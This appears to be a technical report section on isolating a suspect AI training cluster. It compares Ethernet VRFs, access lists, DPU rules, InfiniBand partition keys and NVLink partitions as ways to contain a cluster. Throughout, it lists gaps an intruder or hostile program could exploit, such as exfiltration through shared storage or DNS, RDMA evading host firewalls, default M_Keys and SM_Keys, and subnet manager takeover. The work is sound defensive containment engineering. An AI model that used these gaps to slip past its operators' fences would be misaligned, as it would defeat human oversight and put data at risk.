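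A cluster cut off from shared storage cannot fetch new training data or save checkpoints there, but it can still write to its own drives. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists eight 4 TB data drives per tray, so 288 trays hold about 9,200 TB, enough for some 500 checkpoints of 18 TB.

If shared storage stays open, data can still leave the cluster without a direct connection to an outside machine. A program inside the cluster could write a file to the storage, and a machine outside could read the file and send it on. An operator who keeps storage available therefore has to make sure that nothing outside the cluster can read what the cluster writes, at least until someone has checked it.

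Juniper's design has a separate storage network with its own switches. On a cluster of that kind, closing every frontend card leaves the path to storage open. The storage systems also connect to Juniper's frontend, so they could become a bridge between the two networks. The operator would need to close the servers' storage ports as well.

### The backend uplinks

Closing the frontend does not affect the links between one pod's GPUs and another's. In Cisco's larger backend design, each pod of 16 racks has its own 64 leaf switches and 48 spine switches. The pods connect to each other only through a third layer of switches, the super-spines. Cisco's cable counts imply that each pod has 2,304 links of 400 Gb/s to that layer. Their total capacity is 921.6 Tb/s, which equals the combined full speed of the pod's backend network cards.

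To separate the pod, an operator would close those 2,304 ports on the 48 spine switches. The GPUs inside could still communicate with each other at full speed, and frontend traffic would continue, but any job running across this pod and others would lose the connection between them. Shutting down the super-spines instead would separate every pod from every other, which is far more disruptive than isolating one pod requires. If the backend spans several buildings, the operator would also have to account for the links to other sites.

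Cisco offers a simpler backend for data centers of up to 64 racks, with only leaves and spines. All the pods share the spines, so no pod has uplinks that lead only to other pods. If an operator closed the uplinks on a pod's leaf switches, the pod's own backend would split into eight groups of two racks. The operator has to create the boundary through network settings instead, such as routing tables on Ethernet or partition keys on InfiniBand.

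Some of those settings may already be in place. Cisco gives each customer its own routing tables, one for the backend and one for the frontend, so one customer's GPUs normally cannot reach another's. If a customer has only the suspect cluster, its backend is isolated before anything goes wrong. This helps much less in a data center where one AI company is the only customer, because all its clusters may share a single routing table.

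The table gives the equipment counts for one 16-rack pod in Cisco's design.

| Cut point | What stops | What still flows | Who else uses the equipment | What the operator changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge firewall | Direct internet traffic | All traffic inside the building | Everyone in the building | Two or more border devices |
| Pod's frontend uplinks | Frontend traffic to the rest of the building | Backend, and some or all frontend traffic in the pod | Other clusters in the pod | 64 ports on 4 spines, or 128 ports on 8 leaves |
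| Server's frontend card or port | All the server's frontend traffic | Backend, NVLink, any separate storage network | Usually nobody | 288 cards, or 576 ports on 8 leaves |
| Storage path | Shared training data and checkpoints | Other frontend traffic, backend, local drives | All customers | One customer's account or virtual network |
| Backend uplinks | GPU traffic to other pods | GPU traffic in the pod, all frontend traffic | Other clusters in the pod | 2,304 ports on 48 spines |

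If the threat is an intruder, the cuts should happen close together in time. CISA warns that attackers may watch for signs of discovery and spread further before the network goes down. It advises coordinating the isolation and arranging it by phone or another channel outside the network. Closing the uplinks and then working through the servers over an afternoon would give an intruder time to find the backend.

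### Why inspecting firewalls stay on the frontend

The cuts described so far need only simple rules that allow or block traffic by address or port. An inspecting firewall also tracks each connection and can check whether a packet belongs to one it has allowed.

Cisco sells a firewall of this kind that runs on the DPU in each server and handles 400 Gb/s, the full speed of the frontend card. Running on the DPU instead of the server's main processor gives the customer less chance to tamper with it and takes no computing power from the AI job. One per tray, or 288 for the pod, would cover all 115.2 Tb/s of frontend capacity.

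Covering the backend at the same speed would take 2,304 of these firewalls, or eight per tray. Delay would probably be a bigger problem than cost, because a firewall that slowed a few connections would slow the whole run. The firewalls might not catch much either, since gradients are long arrays of numbers that would be hard to distinguish from stolen model parameters.

Operators therefore inspect traffic on the frontend and rely on simple rules between GPUs on the backend. These rules can allow or block communication between two servers, but operators cannot easily check what the servers send.

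### Fencing compared with stopping the job

Stopping the job is more precise than any of these cuts because it can end one run without affecting any other job on the same servers and switches. It also ends the computation, which a fence does not.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service the company has built that tracks every research workload that generates model output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), to stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it does not. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests by default.

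That default is a good safeguard, but the check runs in software on the cluster, so an intruder with full control of the servers might be able to remove it. A run that only learns from stored text requests no model output, so the check would presumably not stop it.

Blocking the cluster's traffic at the network switches needs no cooperation from the servers and leaves their memory intact for investigators. Stopping a job can destroy that evidence, especially if the servers then go back into the pool for other customers. NVIDIA tells cloud operators to wipe a server's memory, erase its local drives and restore its firmware to a known good state before another customer uses it. These steps protect customers' data, but running them automatically could erase the evidence.

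Copying memory out of a fenced cluster as evidence is slow. A GB300 tray has up to 1 TB of ordinary memory and 1.152 TB of GPU memory. Copying all of it through the tray's 1 Gb/s management port would take almost five hours, even if investigators had tools that could read both kinds through that port. CISA recommends capturing memory from a sample of affected machines, which is more realistic than copying it from all 288 trays.

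Partitioning the cluster does not stop the computation inside it. A model may continue training, and an intruder's program may keep running and erase its own traces. If the concern is stolen parameters or an attack on other systems, the partition deals with the urgent part of the problem. If the concern is what the model will become with more training, the operator also has to stop the run. Partitioning first makes that safer, because the cluster stays cut off even if the stop command fails.

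## How is a cluster fenced off on Ethernet?

Frontend networks run on Ethernet, and so do most new backends. The four main ways to block traffic on them, from bluntest to most selective, are shutting a port, removing a route, giving the cluster its own routing table, and filtering packets with an access list. These methods differ in how much other traffic they cut off and in whether they stop connections that are already open, which matters if an intruder is already copying out a model's parameters.

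### Shutting a port

When an operator shuts a switch port, the link goes down at both ends. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.5.5 (2023 LTS U6)*, a DPU running NVIDIA's routing software then marks its internal interface for that link as down. Packets the server tries to send over the link never reach the switch.

Closing the port stops every open connection on the link, including RDMA connections. Neither end gets a message that the connection has closed, so both keep resending for a while before they give up. If the operator reopens the port soon enough, some connections may resume.

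Everything else on the link stops as well, and the fence has a hole if the operator misses any of the cluster's links.

### Removing a route

A switch that forwards packets by IP address has a routing table, which lists blocks of addresses and the next hop toward each. For every packet, the switch finds the most specific entry that matches the destination and sends the packet to that entry's next hop. If nothing matches, it drops the packet. Switches usually learn these routes from one another through BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), so an operator can make a cluster unreachable by withdrawing the routes to its addresses.

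The switch looks up each packet afresh and keeps no memory of connections. Open connections therefore stall as soon as the tables change.

Deleting a route does not always block the traffic, though. Many routing tables contain a default route, which matches any address without an entry of its own, and the packets may follow that instead. A null route avoids this problem by making the switch discard everything sent to a given block of addresses. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes null routes between customers' networks that should stay apart.

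A fence has to remove the routes in both directions. If only the rest of the building loses its routes to the cluster, packets can't get in, but the cluster's packets can still get out. NVIDIA's *VPC Network Virtualization* describes this as a common configuration fault, in which a server can send but never receives the replies. Most file transfers would fail under those conditions, but a program could still send data out in plain UDP packets, which need no reply.

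Removing routes only from the spines leaves two servers on the same leaf connected, because the leaf forwards traffic between them without involving a spine. In the OpenAI and Microsoft clusters where the network cards choose the path, withdrawing a BGP route does nothing.

### Giving the cluster its own routing table

One switch can hold several routing tables and use a different one for each group of ports. This is called virtual routing and forwarding, and each table is called a VRF. The switch looks up each packet's destination only in the VRF for the port the packet arrived on, so a server cannot reach an address missing from its VRF, even one on the next port.

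To make this work across a whole building, switches mark each packet with a VXLAN network number that identifies its VRF. VXLAN allows 16 million of these numbers, against 4,096 for the older VLAN system (*ScaleAcross*, 2026). The switches share their routes through EVPN (Ethernet VPN), which NVIDIA describes as an extension to BGP. Each route carries a label, and a VRF imports only routes whose labels are on its list.

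Juniper's *Type 5 EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Implementation* follows a RoCE packet between two GPUs that belong to the same tenant but connect to different leaf switches:

1. The first leaf removes the packet's Ethernet header and looks up the destination in the tenant's VRF. The entry points to the second leaf.
2. The first leaf wraps the packet, writes the tenant's VXLAN number on it and addresses it to the second leaf.
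3. A spine switch reads only the outer address and passes the packet on. It has no tenant VRFs.
4. The second leaf unwraps the packet, uses the number to choose the VRF, and finds the port that leads to the destination GPU.

### Two tenants on one leaf switch

Suppose tenants A and B each have one server on leaf 1 and another on leaf 2. Both tenants use a storage system connected to leaf 3 and reach the internet through a border leaf. The table lists leaf 1's instructions for packets from each tenant, before and after the operator fences off tenant A.

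| Destination | From A, before | From A, after | From B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A1 (leaf 1) | Port 1 | Port 1 | Discard |
| Server A2 (leaf 2) | Leaf 2, number 5001 | Leaf 2, number 5001 | Discard |
| Server B1 (leaf 1) | Discard | Discard | Port 2 |
| Server B2 (leaf 2) | Discard | Discard | Leaf 2, number 5002 |
| Storage | Leaf 3, number 5001 | No route | Leaf 3, number 5002 |
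| Any other address | Border leaf, number 5001 | No route | Border leaf, number 5002 |

The "discard" entries are null routes. Without them, a packet from A1 to B1 would match the last row and travel to the border leaf, where a router with routes to both tenants might forward it to B1.

To fence off tenant A, the operator removes the storage connection from tenant A's VRF on leaf 3 and the internet connection from tenant A's VRF on the border leaf. Those two switches stop announcing the routes to storage and the internet, and leaves 1 and 2 delete them. This also closes the return path, because packets from the storage system no longer enter a VRF that contains A1. If A1 is uploading a file at the time, leaf 1 drops its next packet. A1 and A2 can still reach each other, and nothing changes for tenant B.

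The change is small because tenant A's VRF contains only the suspect cluster. If the cluster shared its VRF with others, the operator would have to create a new VRF and move the cluster's ports into it. For the backend of a 1,152-GPU pod, that would mean moving 2,304 ports on 64 leaf switches. Until the last port had moved, some of the cluster's GPUs could not reach the others, so a job that used them all would stall.

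Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* recommends giving each tenant one VRF and one VXLAN number. In its example, the eight GPUs in a server connect to eight different leaf switches, so even a tenant with two servers needs its VRF on all eight switches. An alternative design gives each tenant two VRFs on a leaf and eight VXLAN numbers, but Juniper considers the simpler single-VRF design better for large-scale training.

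### A network card in the wrong VRF

Correct switch settings are not enough to separate tenants that share a server. Juniper gives the example of a server with eight GPUs, one of which runs a tenant's job. The communication software may use either of the two network cards equally close to that GPU, but only one card's port belongs to the tenant's own VRF, and the other's belongs to another tenant's.

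If the software isn't set to use a specific network card, the job's traffic can leave through the wrong one. The leaf then looks up the packets in the other tenant's VRF, as configured. The job may fail to connect, or its traffic may leak into the other tenant's network.

Operators have to check for this configuration error. Juniper's remedy is to set environment variables that name the GPUs and network cards a job may use. These settings prevent accidents, but a hostile program might ignore them. Before relying on a fence, an operator should therefore list every network card that the cluster's jobs can reach and check which VRF each card's switch port belongs to. This is easy when each server has only one tenant, because all the server's backend ports should be in the same VRF.

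### Access lists and security groups

An access list is a set of rules that allow or deny packets by source, destination, protocol and port number. The switch or network card compares each packet with the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Cloud providers offer a similar tool, the security group, which customers attach to machines or networks instead of switch ports.

A new "deny" rule may not stop a connection that is already open. A stateful filter tracks the connections it has allowed and may keep passing their packets after the rules change. A stateless filter checks each packet separately, so the new rule applies to the next packet.

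According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, its security groups are stateful, so when a customer changes a rule, tracked connections continue until they time out. On most types of server, including AWS's GB200 machines, the default timeout for an idle TCP connection is five days. A connection that is copying files isn't idle, so the copy could finish despite the rule change. AWS recommends using its network access lists, which are stateless, to cut traffic immediately.

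AWS's security groups also don't filter queries to AWS's own DNS service. Intruders sometimes send stolen data out in DNS queries, so a fence on AWS needs the separate DNS firewall.

Other providers handle open connections differently. According to Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*, changes to inbound rules apply immediately to existing connections, but changes to outbound rules apply only to new ones. Outbound rules matter most when a cluster may be leaking data, so an operator should test how changing them affects open connections before an emergency.

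Stateless filters are the practical choice for RDMA. Red Hat explains in an OpenShift planning document that RDMA traffic would overwhelm the connection tracking on a DPU. Google Cloud offers a stateless firewall for RoCE networks between virtual machines, but not for bare-metal servers, which customers rent whole.

Google's firewall allows all traffic until the customer adds a rule, and it filters only incoming packets. A customer who wants to stop a suspect cluster from sending therefore has to block its packets at every possible receiver. Google suggests rules that deny all incoming traffic except between machines with matching security tags. With those rules in place, removing the suspect machines' tags should be enough to cut them off.

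### Why rules on the server miss RDMA

RDMA traffic bypasses the Linux firewall and the one in Kubernetes, the software many operators use to run programs across large groups of servers. Access lists in those firewalls therefore can't filter it, although they would require no change to the network.

An RDMA program first has the operating system set up an endpoint, which includes queues that the network card can read. The program then puts its commands directly into the queues, and the operating system never handles the packets that follow, as Red Hat's *Configuring InfiniBand and RDMA networks* explains.

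A Linux firewall rule against UDP port 4791 does not block RoCE version 2, even though the protocol sends its packets to that port. NVIDIA's *RDMA over Converged Ethernet* explains that the network card's hardware handles this traffic entirely, without the usual Ethernet driver. The traffic also does not appear in the server's standard network counters, so an administrator watching them might see an almost idle connection while the card was sending out terabytes.

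An administrator can turn RoCE off in the server's settings, but an intruder with full control of the server could turn it back on.

Kubernetes has the same gap. It runs programs in containers, which are isolated packages that share one operating system, and its network policies control which containers may connect to which. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these policies cover IP traffic but not RDMA.

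Kubernetes network policies don't reliably isolate a cluster, even for ordinary traffic. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, whether a new policy cuts existing connections depends on the network plugin. Most plugins also don't apply the policies to containers that use the server's own network address.

The check can also go in the software library that programs call to set up RDMA. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this to limit how many RDMA connections each tenant can create. But the library runs inside the tenant's own program, which can skip or overwrite the check. *MTRDMA* therefore describes its system as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary.

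RDMA's own protections are weak too. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RoCE version 2 has no built-in encryption, and that earlier researchers found it easy to hijack existing connections despite the memory keys that packets carry. Those keys may slow an intruder, but they don't isolate the cluster, so the isolation rules have to be in the network card, the switch, or access controls that the network itself provides.

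### Access control built into the network

Slingshot, HPE's network for supercomputers, controls access through virtual networks. Each RDMA packet carries the number of a virtual network. With strict enforcement turned on, the switch delivers a packet only if both the sending and receiving network cards have permission to use that virtual network. On each server, the card's driver also has a list of which users may use which virtual networks.

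The driver normally identifies users by their Linux user and group numbers, but this fails with containers. A user with administrator rights inside a container can take on any user or group number. Kubernetes also runs all its containers under one user, so these numbers don't distinguish one container from another.

*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) changed the driver to check the container's network namespace instead. Linux assigns this identifier from outside the container, and programs inside cannot change it. When a job asks for Slingshot access, added software reserves an unused virtual network for it and registers each of its containers with the driver. If no virtual network is available, the containers do not start. Each job can have its own virtual network, which prevents other jobs from reaching it over RDMA.

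Friese and colleagues tested the design on two servers. Throughput and latency stayed within 1% of the results without it, a difference they attribute to normal variation. The median time to start a job rose by 3.5% when they submitted jobs in growing and shrinking batches, and by 1.6% when they submitted 500 at once. The test was very small, but Watson and colleagues have since deployed the design on part of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research. One purpose is to run AI models in isolated environments for users such as the UK AI Security Institute.

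The driver checks permission only when a program creates an endpoint, so a job that is already running can keep using its existing endpoints after the operator changes the driver's list. To fence off that job, the operator would have to withdraw the permission at the switch, which checks every packet.

Watson and colleagues also explain that a program refused access to one virtual network automatically looks for another it is allowed to use. If the operator has left a virtual network open to everyone, the program may end up there.

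### Fencing at the DPU

NVIDIA's Infra Controller, software for managing a cloud provider's servers, puts the VRFs on the DPU in each server. A tenant can create several private networks, and the DPU has a separate VRF for each one that its server belongs to. The DPU looks up each packet's route and wraps the packet in VXLAN, so the leaf switch only has to forward the result. No routes pass between VRFs unless someone explicitly connects them.

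The controller places a server on a separate, operator-only network when the server has no tenant and during setup, repair and return. If a DPU can't get its configuration, for example because the controller has no record of the server, the DPU disconnects the server from every network until it receives instructions. This prevents the failure from connecting the server to the wrong tenant.

NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations* describes the setting that moves a server to the operator-only network as an override of the tenant's configuration. The setting could therefore be used to fence off a cluster, but it is awkward to use on a live one. The controller normally applies it according to the server's status, such as when a tenant gives the server up. The move also cuts the server off from every tenant's machines, including servers in its own cluster that have not yet moved, and would put suspect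 machines on a network reserved for the operator.

Changing the routes of the cluster's private network is more precise. Each private network has a routing profile, which lists the outside routes the network imports. Many tenants may use the same profile, so deleting the internet route from it could take all of them offline. An operator would do better to prepare a closed profile for use only in emergencies.

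Even a closed profile may leave some routes in place. A separate site-wide list gives every private network additional routes, usually to the controller's own services. The data center's routers can also label an internet route with the private network's own number, and the DPU then imports that route regardless of the profile. The operator has to remove it at the routers.

The DPU can filter packets too. NVIDIA's *Network Security Groups* gives the order of the checks that follow the VRF lookup:

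- a site-wide list of forbidden addresses
- the operator's override rules
- the tenant's own security groups

Tenants cannot undo the operator's override rules, but these apply to the whole site, so they are better suited to permanent policy than to isolating one cluster. In an emergency, the operator can edit a tenant's security group directly. A group attached to a server replaces the one attached to its network, so a blocking rule in the network's group would not apply to any server with its own group.

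Long rule lists can also hit a limit. The controller expands each set of rules into every combination of source and destination, so allowing 20 blocks of addresses to reach 20 others produces 400 rules. NVIDIA's sample configuration allows 200 rules per group.

The controller also has a quarantine state, which applies stricter rules to a server under investigation without removing it from its tenant's network. This is the system's closest equivalent to a purpose-built fence, but the controller triggers it based on the server's status and health alerts, and operators cannot change its rules.

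### The card or the switch

Fencing at the DPU requires no change to the leaf switches, but it depends on the software on each DPU being genuine. NVIDIA recommends that DPUs, like other processors that run an operating system, load only software signed by a trusted party. It also recommends attestation, in which a tamper-resistant chip reports what the machine loaded and a central service compares the report with the expected values.

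Each DPU must also store routes to the other servers in its private networks. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* gives limits in the tens of thousands of routes, the lower of which is 32,000. That is enough for one route to each of the 18,432 trays in a data center with 64 full pods, but a design with several routes per tray could exceed it.

Fencing at the switch depends instead on the switch's software and on an accurate record of which cable leads to which machine. If a technician swaps two cables, a server may end up in another tenant's VRF. This method also takes more configuration, because every leaf that serves the tenant needs the VRF and each of the tenant's ports must be assigned to it.

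The choice between DPU rules and switch rules depends mostly on which network the operator wants to block. NVIDIA describes the Infra Controller's DPU isolation as north-south, meaning it covers the frontend. On backends that use NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, the switches separate the tenants, according to the manual for Armada's data center management software. An operator with this equipment would therefore need DPU rules for the frontend and switch rules for the backend.

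Neither VRFs nor access lists protect tenants who share a network card from each other. Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which one tenant sent a steady 91.5 Gb/s over a 100 Gb/s link. A second tenant on the same card then opened 100 RDMA connections and sent small messages over them. The card ran out of fast memory for tracking connections, and the first tenant's throughput fell to 3.3 Gb/s, even though the link was less than half full. A VRF or access list would not have prevented this, because the second tenant sent only permitted traffic.

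## How is a cluster fenced off on InfiniBand and NVLink?

An Ethernet fence consists of settings on many separate switches or network cards. On an InfiniBand network, a single program, the subnet manager, configures every switch and card, so an operator can fence off a cluster by changing one list of ports. But the same program serves every other cluster on that network, so a fault in it can affect machines on both sides of the fence. NVLink has its own manager and partitions.

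### The subnet manager

NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes how the subnet manager sets up a network. The subnet manager discovers the switches and network cards and how the cables connect them. It gives each port an address, computes the paths between addresses, and writes the switches' forwarding tables. It also writes a table of partition keys (P_Keys) into each port. These keys determine which ports may communicate, and servers cannot choose their own.

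The subnet manager then keeps sweeping the network for changes, such as a failed link or a restarted server. NVIDIA includes a subnet manager in UFM (Unified Fabric Manager), its InfiniBand management software. NVIDIA's *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties* lists a default sweep interval of ten seconds. A simpler version runs on a switch and, according to NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager*, can manage up to 2,048 nodes.

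A partition is a set of ports that are allowed to communicate with each other, wherever they are in the network. So even on a flat network, the operator can put the servers of one training run in their own partition without needing a switch that serves only them.

### Partition keys

A P_Key is a 16-bit number. The lower 15 bits are the partition number, and the top bit is 1 if the port is a full member of the partition and 0 if it is a limited member. Two ports can communicate only if their partition numbers are equal and at least one of them is a full member, so two limited members cannot communicate with each other.

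RDMAmojo's *Partition Key (P_Key)*, a guide for programmers, gives examples in hexadecimal, where a first digit of 8 means the top bit is 1 and the key is a full member's. The keys 0x8001 and 0x0001 match because both are for partition 1 and the first is a full member's. Two ports that both have 0x0001 cannot communicate because neither is a full member, and 0x8002 matches neither key because it is for partition 2. The 15-bit partition number allows 32,768 values, far fewer than VXLAN allows but enough to give each customer or large job its own partition in most data centers.

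Limited membership is useful for shared services. If a storage system is a full member of a partition and its customers are limited members, each customer can exchange messages with the storage but not with the other customers. Making a suspect cluster a limited member of the storage partition would therefore not stop it from writing data to storage. NVIDIA's explanation of one diagram describes limited members as only able to receive messages, but the rule in the same document also lets them send to full members.

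When a program opens a connection, it picks an entry in its port's key table by position. The network card puts that key on every packet, and the receiving card compares it with the key for its own end of the connection. If they don't match, the receiving card drops the packet without notifying the sender.

### Fencing one server

Suppose servers A and B train a model together, server C belongs to another team, and all three use storage node S. The operator's partition file could contain these two lines, with letters in place of the ports' 64-bit hardware numbers:

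```
Training=0x5 : A=full, B=full ;
Storage=0x6 : S=full, A=limited, B=limited, C=limited ;
```

The table lists which pairs can communicate before and after each of two possible fences. The first fence removes A from both partitions. The second treats A and B as a cluster and removes both from the storage partition only.

| Pair | Before | A fenced alone | A and B fenced together |
|---|---|---|---|
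| A and B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and S | Yes | No | No |
| B and S | Yes | Yes | No |
| C and S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | No | No | No |
| B and C | No | No | No |

If the operator removed only A's storage key, A could still send data to B, and a program on B could pass it on to S. If the fence leaves the training partition in place, the operator must therefore remove the storage key from every server in that partition.

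In a real partition file, one partition can take several lines. NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, part of the UFM manual, gives a limit of 4,096 characters per line, enough for about 200 ports. A SuperPOD unit of 576 GPUs, with one InfiniBand port per GPU, would need three lines. The subnet manager merges all lines with the same partition number, so deleting a port from one line has no effect if another line still includes it.

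UFM generates the main partition file and doesn't allow manual edits to it, but operators can add lines in a separate file. At sites that use the Infra Controller, operators should change partition settings there, because the controller reapplies its own settings every minute and would undo a change made directly in UFM.

### The default partition

The example works only if the servers share no other partition, but by default they share one. Every InfiniBand network has a default partition, number 0x7FFF, through which servers and the subnet manager communicate. UFM initially makes every server port a full member of this partition. Every pair in the table, including A and C, could then communicate through it, whatever the other two partitions allowed.

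NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* therefore tells operators to make all servers limited members of the default partition and keep UFM as a full member. UFM can then reach every server, but the servers cannot use this partition to reach each other. According to NVIDIA, the Infra Controller raises a security alert if it finds that one of its ports has full membership.

A fenced server can still communicate with some devices under this arrangement, because UFM also makes switches, routers and gateways full members of the default partition. A gateway connects InfiniBand to Ethernet, so a fenced server that can reach one may be able to communicate outside the fence. An operator with gateways should test this before relying on the fence.

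The protection can also fail if OpenSM, the subnet manager that UFM runs, cannot find or read its partition file, because OpenSM then makes every port a full member of the default partition. A damaged disk or a mistake with file permissions could therefore open the whole network. Forgetting the rule for the default partition would not open it, because OpenSM makes the servers limited members when the file exists but lacks that rule.

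### Protecting the keys

The management key (M_Key) is meant to stop an intruder with full control of a server from putting a deleted P_Key back into the port's table. The subnet manager gives each port an M_Key, and the port rejects any change to its settings that arrives without it. The port can also report the attempt to the subnet manager.

M_Keys work like passwords and don't encrypt anything, so they are effective only if kept secret. By default, UFM uses a single M_Key of zero for the whole network, which anyone could guess. NVIDIA recommends a different random key for each port, replaced every 24 hours.

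M_Key protection can lapse. When a port receives a management packet with the wrong M_Key, it notifies the subnet manager and waits for a response. If none arrives within the "lease period", for which NVIDIA recommends 60 seconds, the port stops requiring the key. This lets a replacement subnet manager take over after a failure, but an intruder who could stop the subnet manager from responding for a minute might be able to take over the port too. Setting the lease period to zero makes the protection permanent but removes that way to recover.

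The network card's firmware can also block the server from sending or receiving subnet management packets. NVIDIA offers this mainly for servers that customers rent whole, along with a lock that stops customers with administrator rights from changing the setting.

Partition files also depend on each card reporting its true hardware number. A compromised card could report the number of a card outside the cluster. The subnet manager refuses to configure cards with duplicate numbers, which prevents the impersonation but could also disconnect the server whose card was impersonated. NVIDIA's remedy is a file that lists which device belongs on each switch port, so the subnet manager no longer has to rely on the number the card reports.

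### Who checks the keys

IETF's *InfiniBand Partitioning* says the standard requires network cards to check partition keys but makes checks by switches and routers optional. UFM turns on the switch checks by default for traffic in both directions, as does the OpenSM package in AlmaLinux.

The switch check matters most when the fenced server is hostile. Removing A from the training partition deletes the key from A's table, but B is still a member and keeps its copy. If only the cards checked keys, A's card could run altered firmware that keeps putting the old key on its packets, and B's card would accept them. The switch port connected to A has its own list of the keys A may use, so it drops those packets.

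Switches can hold only a limited number of keys. In *Issues with Assigning 64 PKeys for Each Server in Cluster*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes trying to give every server 64 keys. The first 32 worked, but connections using the others failed, and the switch reported bad partition keys to the subnet manager. A fence that moves servers into a new emergency partition could run into this limit, though one that only removes keys cannot.

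### What happens to open connections

NVIDIA's documentation does not make clear whether removing a key closes the connections that use it. NVIDIA's *Events* mentions only that the program receives a notice when its port's key table changes. According to RDMAmojo, a packet with the wrong key does not change the state of the receiver's connection.

The data should stop anyway, because the card and the switch check the key on every packet, not just when a connection opens. An intruder copying a file over InfiniBand could not continue, even though the connection still looked open for a while. This is an advantage over AWS's security groups, which may let an existing transfer finish.

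How long the connection appears open depends on the program's settings. Most training jobs on NVIDIA GPUs communicate through the NCCL library. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* lists NCCL's default InfiniBand timeout setting as 20, or $4.096\ \mu\text{s} \times 2^{20}$, which is about 4.3 seconds. NCCL allows seven retries by default, so the connection fails with an error after at least 34 seconds. If the operator restores the key before then, the connection may recover.

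An optional Linux security feature can close connections as soon as they lose permission to use a key. But it runs on the server, so an intruder with full control might disable it.

Changing the key table can also disrupt connections that should survive. A connection refers to its key by position in the table. Levy and Etigin warn in *fix pkey change handling and remove the cahce* that a subnet manager may reorder the table when it reconfigures the network or when a replacement subnet manager takes over. Their patch makes one Linux network driver look up the key's new position. Programs that don't do this could lose a connection even though their port still has the right key. Servers that belong to several partitions, such as storage nodes shared by many clusters, are most at risk.

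### Removing a key or disabling a port

The operator can also disable the switch port that connects a server to the network. The table compares the two methods.

| | Removing a partition key | Disabling the switch port |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Traffic in that partition | All InfiniBand traffic on the link |
| GPU traffic inside the cluster | Continues if the cluster has its own partition | Stops for that port |
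| Subnet management packets | Continue | Stop |
| What the fence relies on | The subnet manager and the key checks | The switch |
| How to reverse it | Add the key again | Enable the port and wait for the subnet manager to configure it |

Removing P_Keys is better than disabling ports when a training run must continue inside the fence, and it is easier to limit to one service, such as storage. Disabling ports suits a server the operator no longer trusts at all, because it also closes the default partition and blocks management packets, which are exempt from the P_Key check. As on Ethernet, open connections on a disabled port last until their retries run out.

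InfiniBand switches have a separate management connection, so an operator can usually disable a port even when the subnet manager has failed or an intruder controls it. That makes port shutdown a useful backup for a partition-based fence.

### One manager on both sides of the fence

A subnet manager is a program that controls one part of an InfiniBand network, called a subnet, and only one can be active on each subnet. If the fenced cluster shares a subnet with other clusters, they all depend on the same subnet manager.

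If the subnet manager crashes, the fence should stay in place, because the switches and network cards store the partition tables in their own hardware. Traffic on established paths will probably continue too. But until a subnet manager is running again, the operator can't add or remove partition keys, and nothing will configure servers that restart.

Standby subnet managers reduce this risk. With UFM's default settings, a standby checks on the active manager every ten seconds and considers it down after four failed checks, or about 40 seconds. The lease on the M_Keys lasts 60 seconds, so a healthy standby should take over before ports drop their protection. Programs then have to renew any subscriptions they held with the old manager. NVIDIA tells operators with several tenants to install UFM in its high-availability mode.

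The fenced cluster can also overload the subnet manager with requests. Servers query it for information about paths and services, and a fence could trigger a burst of queries as programs that have lost their connections look for new ones. An intruder could also cause an overload deliberately. NVIDIA's remedy is to limit the number of requests each port can make per second, and the subnet manager discards the rest.

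A more serious danger is that an intruder could take over as subnet manager, which would give them control of every partition on the subnet. When two subnet managers are on the same subnet, the one with the higher priority takes control, or the one with the lower hardware number if their priorities are equal. Legitimate subnet managers also share a secret, the SM_Key, but UFM sets it to 1 by default. NVIDIA recommends a random value and a list of the machines allowed to run a subnet manager. UFM disables that list by default.

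If the operator makes a physical cut by disabling all the links between the suspect cluster and the rest of the network, the subnet manager will usually end up on only one side. The GPUs on the other side may keep communicating over their existing paths, but without a subnet manager, nothing there can repair those paths after a failure or bring a restarted port back into service. A standby subnet manager on that side, if there is one, may take over. If it does, both halves will have an active subnet manager when the operator reconnects them, and only one can stay active. The operator should choose which one before reconnecting the halves, especially if an intruder may have controlled the fenced side.

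### NVLink partitions

P_Keys on the backend have no effect on NVLink. Each rack's NVLink network has its own control software, NMX-Controller, which runs on one of the rack's NVLink switches. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, NMX-Controller includes a separate subnet manager.

An NVLink partition is a group of GPUs that can share memory over NVLink. NVIDIA states that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them. NVLink partitions have no limited members, and a GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, so NVLink has no equivalent of a storage node that several partitions share. A partition also cannot span more than one NVLink domain, which NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* defines as a 72-GPU rack or two 36-GPU racks cabled together.

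All 72 GPUs start in a default partition. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* explains how to split them into two groups of 36:

1. Delete the default partition, leaving the rack with no partitions.
2. Create two empty partitions.
3. Add the GPUs one at a time, which takes 72 commands or a short script.
4. Reset the GPUs or reboot their servers so that they register the new partitions.

NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs and advises operators to pause them first. In an emergency, this would disturb everyone using the rack. The default partition holds all 1,024 of the rack's multicast groups, which let a GPU send the same data to several others efficiently. To give a new partition any of these groups, an operator must first delete the default partition, which the other jobs in the rack are using. A new partition with no multicast groups might avoid this, but communication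 inside it would probably be slower.

The reset in the last step would also erase the GPUs' memory, as cutting the power would. NVIDIA's instructions are unclear about whether GPUs in different partitions can still reach each other before the reset. Until an operator has tested this, it is safest to assume that a new NVLink partition isolates GPUs only after the reset.

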